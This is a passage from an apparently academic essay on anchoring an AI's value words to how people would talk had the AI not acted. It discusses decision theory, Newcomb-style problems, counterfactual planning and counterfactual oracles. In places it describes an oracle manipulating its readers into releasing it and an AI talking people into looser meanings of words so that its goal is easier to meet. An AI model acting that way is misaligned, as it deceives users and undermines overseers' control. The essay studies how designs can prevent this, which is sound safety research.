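An engineer who meant to press a switch and finds that she hasn't will press it a moment later. To keep the AI off for a year, the intervention has to hold the switch off while the staff keep wanting to turn it on. The designer can accept their bewilderment as part of the twin world or cut further back, perhaps at the decision to fund the project. An earlier cut makes a more natural story but removes more, because without the project nobody builds the AI's prototypes, and any effect they had on people's usage disappears too.

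A cut at the switch also leaves in place what people already knew about the AI. By launch day, journalists may have argued for months about what an AI should count as consent, and lawyers may have drafted rules for it. All of that came before the switch, so it still happens in the twin world, even though the AI is never switched on there. The problem is even harder if people can predict what the AI would have done.

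### If the past had already settled the press

Laws of nature are *deterministic* if they and the state of the world at any one time together settle its state at every other time. If our laws are deterministic, then they and the state of the world a million years ago already settled that somebody would press the switch. So we cannot suppose that nobody pressed it while keeping both the past and the laws exactly as they are.

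McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, describes the most influential answer, from the philosopher David Lewis. The most similar world in which nobody presses the switch matches ours until shortly before the press, when a *small miracle* occurs, a local violation of our laws of nature just big enough to stop it. *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who does not press the button on his washing machine. In the most similar worlds where he does, perhaps a single extra neuron fires, and everything afterward follows the usual laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and change the past, so that history looks the same on the large scale but differs in its microscopic details all the way back to the beginning of the universe.

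The choice between these accounts hardly affects the meaning of "harm". On either one, the same people are speaking the same language on the eve of the launch. McNamara repeats an example of Dorr's in which Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake. Likewise, if the switch had stayed off, some physics textbooks would have been wrong, but their readers would not have known and would have gone on using their words as before.

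A small miracle, such as a neuron breaking a law of physics, is also a much milder supposition than a false output, because only the false output is a contradiction: it requires a program to return something other than what it returns.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has shown that the choice matters more when people use such counterfactuals to make decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would have the best expected consequences. In one of Ahmed's cases, which McNamara sets out, you are almost certain that a proposition L states the true, deterministic laws. You can take a bet that pays $1 if L is true or one that pays $1 if L is false. The first bet is obviously better. But suppose L is true and you take the first bet. On Lewis's account, if you had taken the second, a small miracle would have made L false, and you would have won that bet too. Causal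 decision theory therefore permits you to take the second bet, even though you are almost certain that L is true.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a similar case about the past. Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the distant past and the laws of nature settled that she would now take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suzie cannot affect the distant past, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory says she should take Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

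Dorr's account gives the sensible answer for Suzie, because on that account the past would have been different if she had chosen differently. But it does not give the sensible answer in a variant that Gallow describes. You are certain that the universe began in state c. The first bet pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. You should take the first bet, but on Dorr's account, if you had taken the second, the universe would have begun in a different state and you would have won $11.

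In each case the payoff depends on the laws or the remote past. How people use "harm" depends on these only through ordinary events, so an anchor can withstand these objections. The replies to Ahmed still matter because they differ on what kind of thing a twin world is.

Gallow's reply uses causal models. Your choice has no causal influence on the laws or on how the universe began, so an intervention on your choice leaves both as they were, and causal decision theory then favours the sensible bets. Gallow accepts that if you had chosen otherwise, there would have been no miracle, and also that the universe would have begun in the same way, but gives up the rule of inference that lets us combine these two claims. Under determinism, the combined claim would imply that you would have chosen exactly as you did. On this view, the twin world can be more like a collection of answers, each taken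 from a small model, than a complete possible world. A single model containing the choice, the laws and the initial state would break Gallow's requirement that every combination of values of a model's variables be possible.

The theory defended in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* can instead allow impossible worlds into its account of counterfactuals. That would weaken the case for cutting at the switch, since a theorist who accepts impossible worlds to keep the laws fixed has less reason to reject one in which A(h) is "none". McNamara argues that what we hold fixed depends on the question at issue in the conversation. That may well be true of people, but an AI's goal is not part of a conversation, so the designer would have to write down what stays fixed.

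### Writing the other world by hand

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes that designers draw two causal diagrams. The learning world represents the agent's real situation and what it learns there. The planning world deliberately differs from reality. The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world and then performs that action in the real one. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function while the agent has less incentive to manipulate them.

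The designer could draw a planning world in which no arrow runs from the AI's actions to people's usage, and define a value word such as "harm" by how people use it there. "None" is just a constant in this diagram, so the definition never supposes that A(h) is "none". The AI has to compute what the diagram implies, and the counterfactual is true by stipulation.

Holtman distinguishes between using a model as a theory of a world and using it as a specification. Suppose a model describes a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. If both dice show 1 and the player records a score of 12, the model is wrong as a theory of the game, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Holtman's models are specifications for agents, so Holtman can set aside the philosophical dispute over Pearl's counterfactuals.

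The dispute comes back when we ask why the AI should care about the planning world. Gallow remarks that it is trivial to write down a causal model in which Donald Trump's 2016 victory depended on whether Gallow cut his toenails that day. A designer could just as easily write down a planning world in which people apply "harm" only to broken bones. The AI would then have a definite goal, but one that has little to do with what people mean. The goal reflects what people mean only if the model's equations describe how their language really develops.

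Once the AI is running, it learns those equations from a world that contains it. Everitt and colleagues state that for this to work, the mechanisms must be learnable and stable, and must operate the same way in the actual world and the twin world. That may hold for how children pick up words from their parents, but is less likely to hold for how newspapers choose their words if most of their writers have come to rely on the AI.

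### What chance leaves open

The designer must also decide which chance events the two worlds share. Holtman alters the dice game by putting a 6 on every side of the red die, and gives a 5/6 probability that the altered game scores higher. That is correct if both worlds share the green die's throw, because the altered game then scores higher unless the real red die shows a 6. If each world throws its own green die, the probability is 20/27, or about 74 per cent.

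The same decision can reverse the answer about usage. Suppose trials across many towns show that people come to use "consent" loosely in half the towns with the AI and in half the towns without it. In one town, the AI acted and usage became loose. In one possible model, each town has a hidden disposition that makes its usage loose or strict whatever the AI does, so usage here would have been loose without the AI too. In another, half the towns become loose only with the AI and the other half only without it, so usage here would have been strict without the AI. Both models fit every trial. The designers of the wristband robot faced the same problem when they had to decide whether a human check was a fresh draw or already bound to happen.

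*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) addresses this problem by calculating the lowest and highest probabilities that any model consistent with the data allows. For the town these are 0 and 1, so the AI learns nothing from them. The paper narrows such ranges with extra assumptions. One of these, *counterfactual stability*, says that the observed outcome stays the same unless the change of action favours some other outcome more. The AI made no difference to the odds in these towns, so under this assumption usage would certainly have been loose.

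Beckers, by contrast, argues that if the model already includes every real cause, a hidden disposition is only a mathematical device, and the outcome with the AI is no evidence about the outcome without it. On this view, the town would have had an even chance of loose or strict usage without the AI. Beckers proves that three recent proposals agree on questions of this kind. The statistician Philip Dawid regards a counterfactual as meaningless when no real fact corresponds to the hidden disposition.

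When a model's equations are deterministic and its variables are real, Beckers accepts Pearl's method in full, since it gives exactly one answer for any given background facts. But Beckers also proves that, even if physics is deterministic, a model can involve chance that no further real variable would remove. This can happen when the model's concepts are coarser than the physical facts. Nobody has decided how "civil war" or "inflation", two of Beckers's examples, correspond to arrangements of particles, and the same is true of "consent". Computer programs are easier to model, because people built them and can list everything that affects them. A designer may therefore be able to give a complete causal model of the AI but not of the people whose usage is supposed to guide it.

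Some statisticians doubt that a goal should depend at all on what would have happened. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an objection in which a Russian roulette player chooses between a gun that gives a 5/6 chance of survival and one that gives a 6/7 chance. Suppose choosing the first gun scores 1 if the player survives but would have died with the second, while choosing the second scores only ½ if the player survives but would have died with the first. If the two outcomes are independent, the more dangerous gun has the higher expected score. Koch and colleagues reply that the same kind of choice can make sense in other settings with the same probabilities. If about 83 per cent of arrestees would avoid rearrest when released and 86 per cent under cash bail, a judge might still choose release because they give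 more weight to harm the court causes than to harm it prevents.

They also prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent choice under risk, provided that the options include what would have happened as well as what did. A goal anchored to a counterfactual can therefore be coherent. But data can determine its expected value in every population only if the score is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of just one possible action.

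A counterfactual anchor generally fails this condition because it judges the actual outcome by the twin world's standard. Suppose an AI's plan has an even chance of annoying people, and people in the twin world have an even chance of using "harm" broadly enough to include annoyance. The AI does harm if both are true. Depending on how the two are connected, the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to ½, and no experiment can reveal the connection, because nobody observes both worlds at once. The formula from Carroll and colleagues gives ¼, because it averages over the standards people might have had, ignoring how the actual world turned out. This makes the goal easier to compute, but it understates the probability of harm if, say, an anxious public is both easier to annoy and quicker to call annoyance harm.

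## A public that can predict the AI: three readings, three meanings

If nobody had pressed the switch, people would still have had their beliefs about the AI from before launch day, and those beliefs can affect how they talk. Suppose they can run the AI's code and see what it will do. We then have to decide whether "had the AI not acted" also means "had people expected it not to act". The causal, logical and evidential readings differ on this and can give the same value word very different meanings.

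### Three figures for "consent"

In this invented example, an AI manages medical records, and it "acts" if it passes patients' records to researchers whenever the patients have not objected. The culture in which its builders work is equally likely to be bold or cautious. The AI acts with probability 0.9 if the culture is bold and 0.1 if it is cautious. Each possible program is deterministic, so these probabilities concern which program the builders write. Before launch, the public runs the code on the history that the AI will face, and so predicts its behaviour exactly.

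People use "consent" loosely if they count silence as consent. They are more likely to do so if they expect the AI to act, and also if the culture, which they share with the builders, is bold. Let F be 1 if the public forecasts action and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the culture is bold and 0 if it is cautious. Then

$$P(\text{loose}) = 0.1 + 0.4F + 0.4B.$$

The act itself does not appear in the formula, because usage responds only to the forecast and the culture.

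The AI in fact acts, which is evidence about its builders and raises the probability of a bold culture from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. How likely is it that people would have used "consent" loosely if the AI had not acted?

On the causal reading, we intervene on the action and hold fixed everything it did not cause. The public made its forecast before the action, so F is still 1, and the culture is still bold with probability 0.9. The answer is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86.

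On the logical reading, we suppose the program returns "none". The public ran the same program, so it would have seen "none" too, and F is 0. The culture does not depend on what the program computes, so its probability of being bold stays at 0.9. The answer is 0.1 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.46.

On the evidential reading, we condition on the AI not acting. F is again 0, but an AI that does not act probably comes from a cautious culture, so the probability of a bold culture is only 0.1. The answer is 0.1 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.14.

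| Reading | Public's forecast | Chance that the culture is bold | Chance of loose usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Action | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Logical | No action | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Evidential | No action | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The evidential figure is correct only for someone who does not yet know the code. Anyone who has run the code gives "none" a probability of zero, so they cannot condition on it.

The forecast accounts for the whole 0.40 gap between the causal and logical figures, and the culture accounts for the 0.32 gap between the logical and evidential figures. If we knew the builders were bold, the logical and evidential figures would both be 0.50, and the causal figure would be 0.90. If nobody could forecast the AI and F were always 0, the causal and logical figures would both be 0.46. A designer can therefore ignore the choice of reading only if people do not foresee what the AI will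 do and nothing else links its behaviour to their usage.

On the causal reading, the probability that people use the word loosely is the same as in the actual world. This reading therefore implies that the AI has made no difference to how people use the word, even though they would have been much less likely to use it loosely if they had found a different program when they ran the code.

### Newcomb's problem, the twins and the lesion

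Decision theorists have the same disagreement about how to choose. In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor has put either $1,000,000 or nothing in a closed box. A transparent box beside it contains $1,000. You can take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), her past predictions were right 99 per cent of the time.

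Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both is worth $11,000, because the closed box is then probably empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in the box or not, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

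The *twin prisoner's dilemma* replaces the predictor with a copy. Two people who reason identically are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Your choice does not affect your twin's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is strong evidence that your twin will cooperate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious".

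In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99 per cent of the time, while people without it get cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest form, recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Most people find that recommendation absurd. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because smoking can't give you the lesion.

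In the consent example, the public's forecast corresponds to the predictor or the twin, and the builders' culture corresponds to the lesion. The causal reading leaves both as they were, while the evidential reading changes both. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two kinds of case alike, and so cannot both take one box and smoke. The logical reading comes from a theory that recommends taking one box and smoking.

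### Treating the forecast as another run of the same function

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor's model of you gives the same answer as you do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it, and they recommend choosing as though you were setting the function's output in every system that computes it.

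We can compare the theory with causal decision theory by looking at where each one intervenes:

$$\text{CDT: } \max_a \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\, x\big) \qquad \text{FDT: } \max_a \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and P is its beliefs. G is a graph of which facts depend on which, including mathematical facts. A causal agent intervenes on its physical act, while a functional agent intervenes on the variable for what its decision function returns. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on that variable, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not compute anything about the smoker's decision, so smoking doesn't change the chance of cancer and the agent smokes.

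Yudkowsky and Soares support this difference with an argument about binding commitments. If a causal decision theorist could commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her, she would, because the commitment would cause a better prediction. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because she would lose a pleasure without changing her arteries. In the consent example, builders who committed their AI to inaction before the public ran the code would likewise change the forecast but not the culture the builders came from.

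The theory needs the graph G as an input, and nobody knows how to construct it in general. Experiments can reveal what causes what, but Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the structure of subjunctive dependence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies the same gap. It describes functional decision theory as a version of causal decision theory that intervenes on a decision rule and uses logical rather than physical causation. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when algorithms are similar.

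### When two programs count as the same function

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there may be no fact for such a theory to describe. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours in a different notation. The physical process is identical either way, so whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret them. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the American economy might also count as running the AI's program, and supposing that the program returns "none" would then change the economy too.

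If the public runs an exact copy of the AI's code, we can reasonably ignore strange interpretations. But people might use a rewritten version, a smaller model trained to imitate the AI, or an engineer's summary of how it works. Under the logical reading, we have to judge each of these before "consent" has a meaning.

People can also predict an agent without running anything like its program. The critique describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If the public never sees the AI's code and expects a bold culture to produce an AI that acts, F always equals B. The forecast does not depend on what the program computes, so it stays fixed under the logical reading, and the logical figure rises from 0.46 to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The causal figure is also 0.82, and the evidential figure is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

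This is a strong objection to functional decision theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. It is a weaker objection to the logical reading of an anchor. If people talk loosely because they know what sort of company built the AI, the program has not influenced them, and a designer who only wants to remove the AI's influence should accept 0.82. The harder problem is that as the public's method changes gradually from judging the company to simulating the code, the logical figure has to move from 0.82 to 0.46, and nobody has said where or how.

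*Counterfactuals: Smoking Lesion vs. Newcomb's* suggests why people find it natural to treat the predictor and the lesion differently. We can imagine the lesion still causing cancer even if its hormones never reached the brain. But a predictor whose predictions ignore the agent's decision no longer seems to be a predictor, because its purpose is to predict. On this account, the right counterfactual depends partly on physics and partly on linguistic convention. That makes it a poor basis for an anchor, even if it may well describe how people reason, because an anchor is supposed to tell the AI what people's words mean without assuming that the AI already knows.

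In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to supposing any mathematical falsehood. One familiar problem is that a falsehood implies everything. Another is that our probabilities become incoherent if we suppose a false output while keeping the axioms of arithmetic, because we are certain of those axioms and they rule the output out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjectures are true, whereas anyone who has run the AI's code knows its output.

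Schwarz also asks what else we should keep fixed when we suppose that a function had returned something different for one problem. Would it still have returned the same answers for others? This matters for an AI that people consult all year. If it had withheld one patient's records, it might still have shared everyone else's, or it might have been a more careful program throughout. People's idea of consent would have developed differently in the two cases.

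### Changing the forecast by ordinary causes

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) handles these problems without logical counterfactuals. It treats each agent's decision theory, D, as an ordinary variable in a structural causal model. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D to the prediction because the predictor may pick up signs of how the agent thinks, such as eye movements or neural activity. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

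Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let Δ be the increase in the chance of a "both boxes" prediction when agents learn causal rather than evidential decision theory. Causal agents do better on average exactly when Δ < x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is one in a thousand, so evidential agents do better unless the prediction barely depends on which theory people learned. In the smoking lesion problem, where the theory affects people's outcomes only through their actions, causal agents do at least as well as evidential ones, provided that both have accurate beliefs.

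The same move works for the consent example. Suppose somebody had replaced the program with one that does nothing, after the culture had shaped the builders but before the public ran the code. The public would have forecast no action, and the culture would have been the same, so the chance of loose usage is 0.46. This is the same as the logical figure, but it requires supposing only that a file had different contents. As with any cut at the program, the designer has to specify which silent program takes the AI's place.

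The replacement also has to come before the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that imagines using a different decision function after the predictor has studied the real one. To keep the prediction accurate, the agent must imagine that the predictor had studied the new function, which brings back the impossible supposition. A similar problem arises if a rival company has independently written a program that computes the same function, and the public runs that program to make its forecast. Replacing our AI's file would not change the rival's, so the forecast would still be "action".

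Sjölander's model also separates averages over a population from claims about one agent. If 60 per cent of people are better off smoking and 40 per cent are worse off, then under standard causal decision theory everyone should smoke. Under Sjölander's "personal decision theory", each person considers what smoking would do to them in particular. An anchor must be personal in this sense. If we intervene to stop the act across all the AIs that builders might produce, there is still an even chance of each forecast and each culture, so loose usage has a probability of 0.50. The causal figure is 0.86 only because we first used the fact that this AI acts.

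Neal defends causal decision theory by looking at how prediction could work. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, you should take both boxes. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, as functionalists hold, you could not tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. In the simulation, your choice causes the prediction, so under causal decision theory you should take one box.

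A public that runs the AI's code is this kind of simulating predictor. If "the AI" covers both the public's test run and the deployed run, we should set both outputs to "none", and the causal figure becomes 0.46. Two separate hardware faults could cause this, so the supposition is possible. If the public only judges the company, there is no test run to change, and the figure stays at 0.82.

### An agreed rule for what would have happened

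Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, so their embedded agents choose by conditioning on their own actions. They prefer this approach partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. They leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

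Conditioning fails for actions that an agent certainly won't take, and the paper's *embedded equilibrium* is a way to handle them. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player asks what would happen if they alone changed policy. This is misleading when the players' policies are related, as with twins. In an embedded equilibrium, the players therefore share what the paper calls a "commonly agreed upon method" for evaluating counterfactuals, which consists of a set of allowed universes and a probability distribution q over them. The players use the real universe's probabilities for what follows an action if that action has some chance of happening there, and q's probabilities if it has none.

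In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose q gives probability 1 − ε to both twins cooperating and a tiny probability ε to both defecting. A twin who considers defecting expects her twin to defect too, because that is what happens in the only universe where she defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. If the agreed rule instead keeps the other player's policy fixed, she expects to gain by defecting, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

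Agents can't always learn from experience which rule is right. Meulemans and colleagues describe identical agents that play the game repeatedly, care only about the current round, and start with some belief α that they are copies. Let m be the probability they initially assign to a randomly drawn policy always defecting against an opponent who always defects. The agents end up cooperating if α > m/(1 + m), and otherwise they always defect. If m is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. Agents that start with α = 0.3 eventually cooperate and agents that start with α = 0.1 never do, but neither pair observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

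If a value word is anchored to people's usage after "none", the distribution q would determine its meaning, because the real AI certainly acts and its designer would have to take that usage from q. The result is 0.14 if q covers the whole range of builders, and 0.46 if q varies the program but keeps the culture bold with probability 0.9. To get 0.86, q would have to include universes in which the public runs the code and still gets the forecast wrong. Agreement on q is enough for an equilibrium, where the players only need to reason in the same way, but it isn't enough to define a value word, because everyone could share a q that misdescribes how people would have talked.

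### Which reading each side would choose

These writers discuss choices rather than anchors, but their theories imply preferences. The purpose of the anchor is to stop the AI from gaining by loosening the word. We can therefore ask how much an AI would expect its own act to raise the chance that its anchor is loose. The answer depends both on the anchor and on the decision theory the AI uses:

| How the AI chooses | Causal anchor | Logical anchor | Evidential anchor |
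|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Functional decision theory | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidential decision theory | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 |

A causal AI treats the forecast and the culture as settled, so it sees nothing to gain under any anchor. A functional AI treats the forecast as depending on its decision. Under the causal anchor, this gives it a reason to be a program that people predict will act, because that prediction loosens the standard. An evidential AI that doesn't know its builders' culture also counts its act as a sign of boldness. It compares 0.86 with 0.14 under the causal anchor and 0.46 with 0.14 under the logical anchor.

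A causal decision theorist can therefore choose the causal reading, as long as the AI is a causal decision theorist too. Ordinary English also gives this reading some support. Schwarz points out that if you can see that a box is empty, and the predictor has been wrong before, you would naturally say that taking only that box would get you an empty box. But Schwarz grants that if the predictor is highly reliable, a backtracking reading is also possible, on which you would get a million. The public in the consent example always forecasts correctly, so ordinary English supports the causal reading less clearly there. A functional decision theorist would choose the logical reading, which removes the effects of the program and keeps the effects of the culture. An evidential decision theorist who worries about the AI's incentives would choose the evidential reading, because the 0.14 figure stays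 the same whatever the AI does.

That stability is not a good enough reason to choose 0.14. A goal that never changes is stable too. The evidential figure also mostly describes people in a cautious culture, while this AI's public probably lives in a bold one. The two sentences about Oswald differ in the same way. Even a convinced evidentialist can accept that difference, because evidential decision theory is about how to choose and does not require "had the AI not acted" to mean "given that the AI does not act".

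The logical figure best fits what the designer wants. When the public's forecast comes from the AI's code, the safest way to obtain this figure is to replace the code before anyone runs it. The evidential figure is the easiest to measure because, if enough similar AIs actually did nothing, anyone could estimate it by counting how people around those AIs talk.

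## Erased outputs: turning the counterfactual into a rare real event

We can observe how people talk around silent AIs only if some AIs are silent, and an AI that knows its own code may be certain that it will act. Conditioning on its inaction then means dividing zero by zero. Mathematicians have ways to define probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, so the evidential reading might still work without any change to the machine.

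### Conditioning on something the code rules out

Some events have probability zero but are still possible. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran gives the example of a point chosen at random on a sphere. The probability that it lies on a given line of longitude is zero, but if it does, the chance that it is in the northern hemisphere is clearly one half. Several theories give that answer, even though the usual ratio formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

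An AI's inaction is a different case, because the AI's code rules it out. The philosopher Alan Hájek holds that the probability of tails given tails is 1 even for someone who has learned that the coin landed heads. Easwaran sees no clear meaning in such a probability, just as the indicative sentence about Oswald becomes hard to interpret once we are certain that its "if" part is false.

A theory can supply numbers anyway, but they are arbitrary. *Popper functions* treat conditional probability as basic and give P(A | B) a value even when P(B) is zero. Pruss (2015) points out in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* that using one Popper function for conditions with positive probability and another for the rest still gives a Popper function. Two AIs could therefore agree about everything that might happen and still give "harm" different meanings, without either breaking a rule of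 probability.

A simpler remedy, mentioned earlier, is to give every action a nonzero probability, which seems right for real hardware. For example, in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), Emma has inspected Dan and knows what data he will receive, but Dan could still change slightly in the seconds before he decides.

But Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that the undefined ratio was never the main problem. They imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action looks bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and there would be many other bad consequences.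 An agent that always goes left for this reason has made a mistake.

The same thing can happen to an anchor. Suppose an AI that manages medical records fails to act only when a hardware fault stops it, which happens in one run out of a million. In the runs where it does not act, a fault has occurred, and people may be talking about lost records and compensation. The definition of "harm" would then come from people who had just been through an accident.

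### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads its answer

A designer can build a more mundane cause for the AI's inaction into the machine. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) does this for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. An ordinary oracle may choose answers that manipulate the people who read them, perhaps into releasing it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* gives an answer, o, and a random event then decides whether anyone will see it. Usually the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterward. Occasionally an erasure, E, occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value, F, and scores the answer against it. The reward is

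$$R' = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which means that the oracle does best by giving the value it expects. Its expected reward is P(E) times the score it expects in an erased run, so its best answer is the expected value of F given E, however small P(E) is. In an erased run the answer reaches nobody and can't influence F. Because the oracle answers before it knows whether there will be an erasure, the answer that people read is also a prediction of what would have happened if nobody had read it.

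The oracle can know that people will almost certainly read its answer and still have no reason to influence them. In their paper on indifference methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't affect the probability of an event, and its reward is constant whenever that event happens, it behaves like an agent that thinks the event impossible. Here the event is people reading the answer, so the oracle acts as if no one will read it, without needing to believe that falsely.

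Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the oracle design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased runs, and its error fell to zero in those runs but not in the others. For the company's published forecast to come true, it would have had to be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If the AI were forecasting how people use a value word, 6 would correspond to their usage without the AI, 7.8 to their usage after the AI had told them that forecast, and 10.5 to a usage the AI had talked them into.

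### The anchor in an erased run

We can now say that a value word means what people mean by it in the rare runs in which a device erases the AI's output. If R_m scores the actual history h by the meaning m, the AI maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_m P(m \mid E)\, R_m(h).$$

This is like the "natural shifts" objective of Carroll and colleagues, with an event that can really happen in place of the inaction policy.

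A real device now makes the earlier cut at the message, so the definition doesn't suppose anything impossible. The probability of an erasure also stays the same however long the AI deliberates, because deliberating can't reveal what a quantum random number generator will produce.

The device also mostly solves the cosmic-ray problem. If it erases the output of one run in a thousand and faults silence one run in a million, only about one in a thousand silent runs is due to a fault. The designer can exclude those too by conditioning on the device's record of an erasure instead of on silence.

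Specifying what to measure is harder. The oracle's question has to be precise enough for an automatic system to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased runs. Similarly, we can learn whether people would count a new kind of surveillance as harm only if somebody in an erased run describes it to them. If the AI invented the surveillance, that description releases part of the output that the device was supposed to erase.

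### Letting the AI work while a human fixes the condition

A machine can score an oracle's answer in an erased run, even though nobody reads it. But an AI whose job is to change the world achieves nothing in a run where the device erases everything it did. The *causal counterfactual*, from the paper on indifference methods, avoids this problem by using runs in which the agent can't control the condition in its goal but can still do the rest of its work.

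Suppose the designer wants an agent to maximise reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't, but the agent can influence X. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace X and "not X" with two other events, Y₁ and Y₀, and give the agent the reward I_{Y₀}R₀ + I_{Y₁}R₁. The two events must meet these conditions:

- The agent's policy does not affect the probability of either event.
- After any history, Y₁ is no more probable than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely. Y₀ is likewise no more probable than "not X" would be under the policy that makes "not X" least likely.
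- Y₁ is statistically independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
- After any history, at least one of Y₁ and Y₀ has a positive probability.

If X is certain whatever the agent does, the second condition makes the probability of Y₀ zero. Y₁ is still possible by the last condition, so the agent maximises R₁. People who settle whether X happens therefore have real control over the agent, which the default policy in the envelope's formula does not give them.

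In the wristband example, X is "the guest has no wristband". Y₀ is "a human checked the guest's ID and the guest is an adult", and Y₁ is "a human checked the guest's ID and the guest is a minor". The human checks one guest in a hundred and corrects any mistake, so a checked adult always ends up with a wristband and a checked minor never does. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving a checked adult and loses one for serving a checked minor. Serving an unchecked guest scores zero, but the robot usually can't tell which guests the human has checked.

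A guest who looks like an adult is one with probability 2/3, so the chance that this guest is a checked adult is 2/300. The robot can expect to earn 2/300 of a point by serving such a guest well, and 1/300 for a guest who looks like a minor. Neither figure depends on what the robot did at the door, so only the penalties for mistakes and ID checks now affect its decision there, and it gives wristbands to the guests who look like adults.

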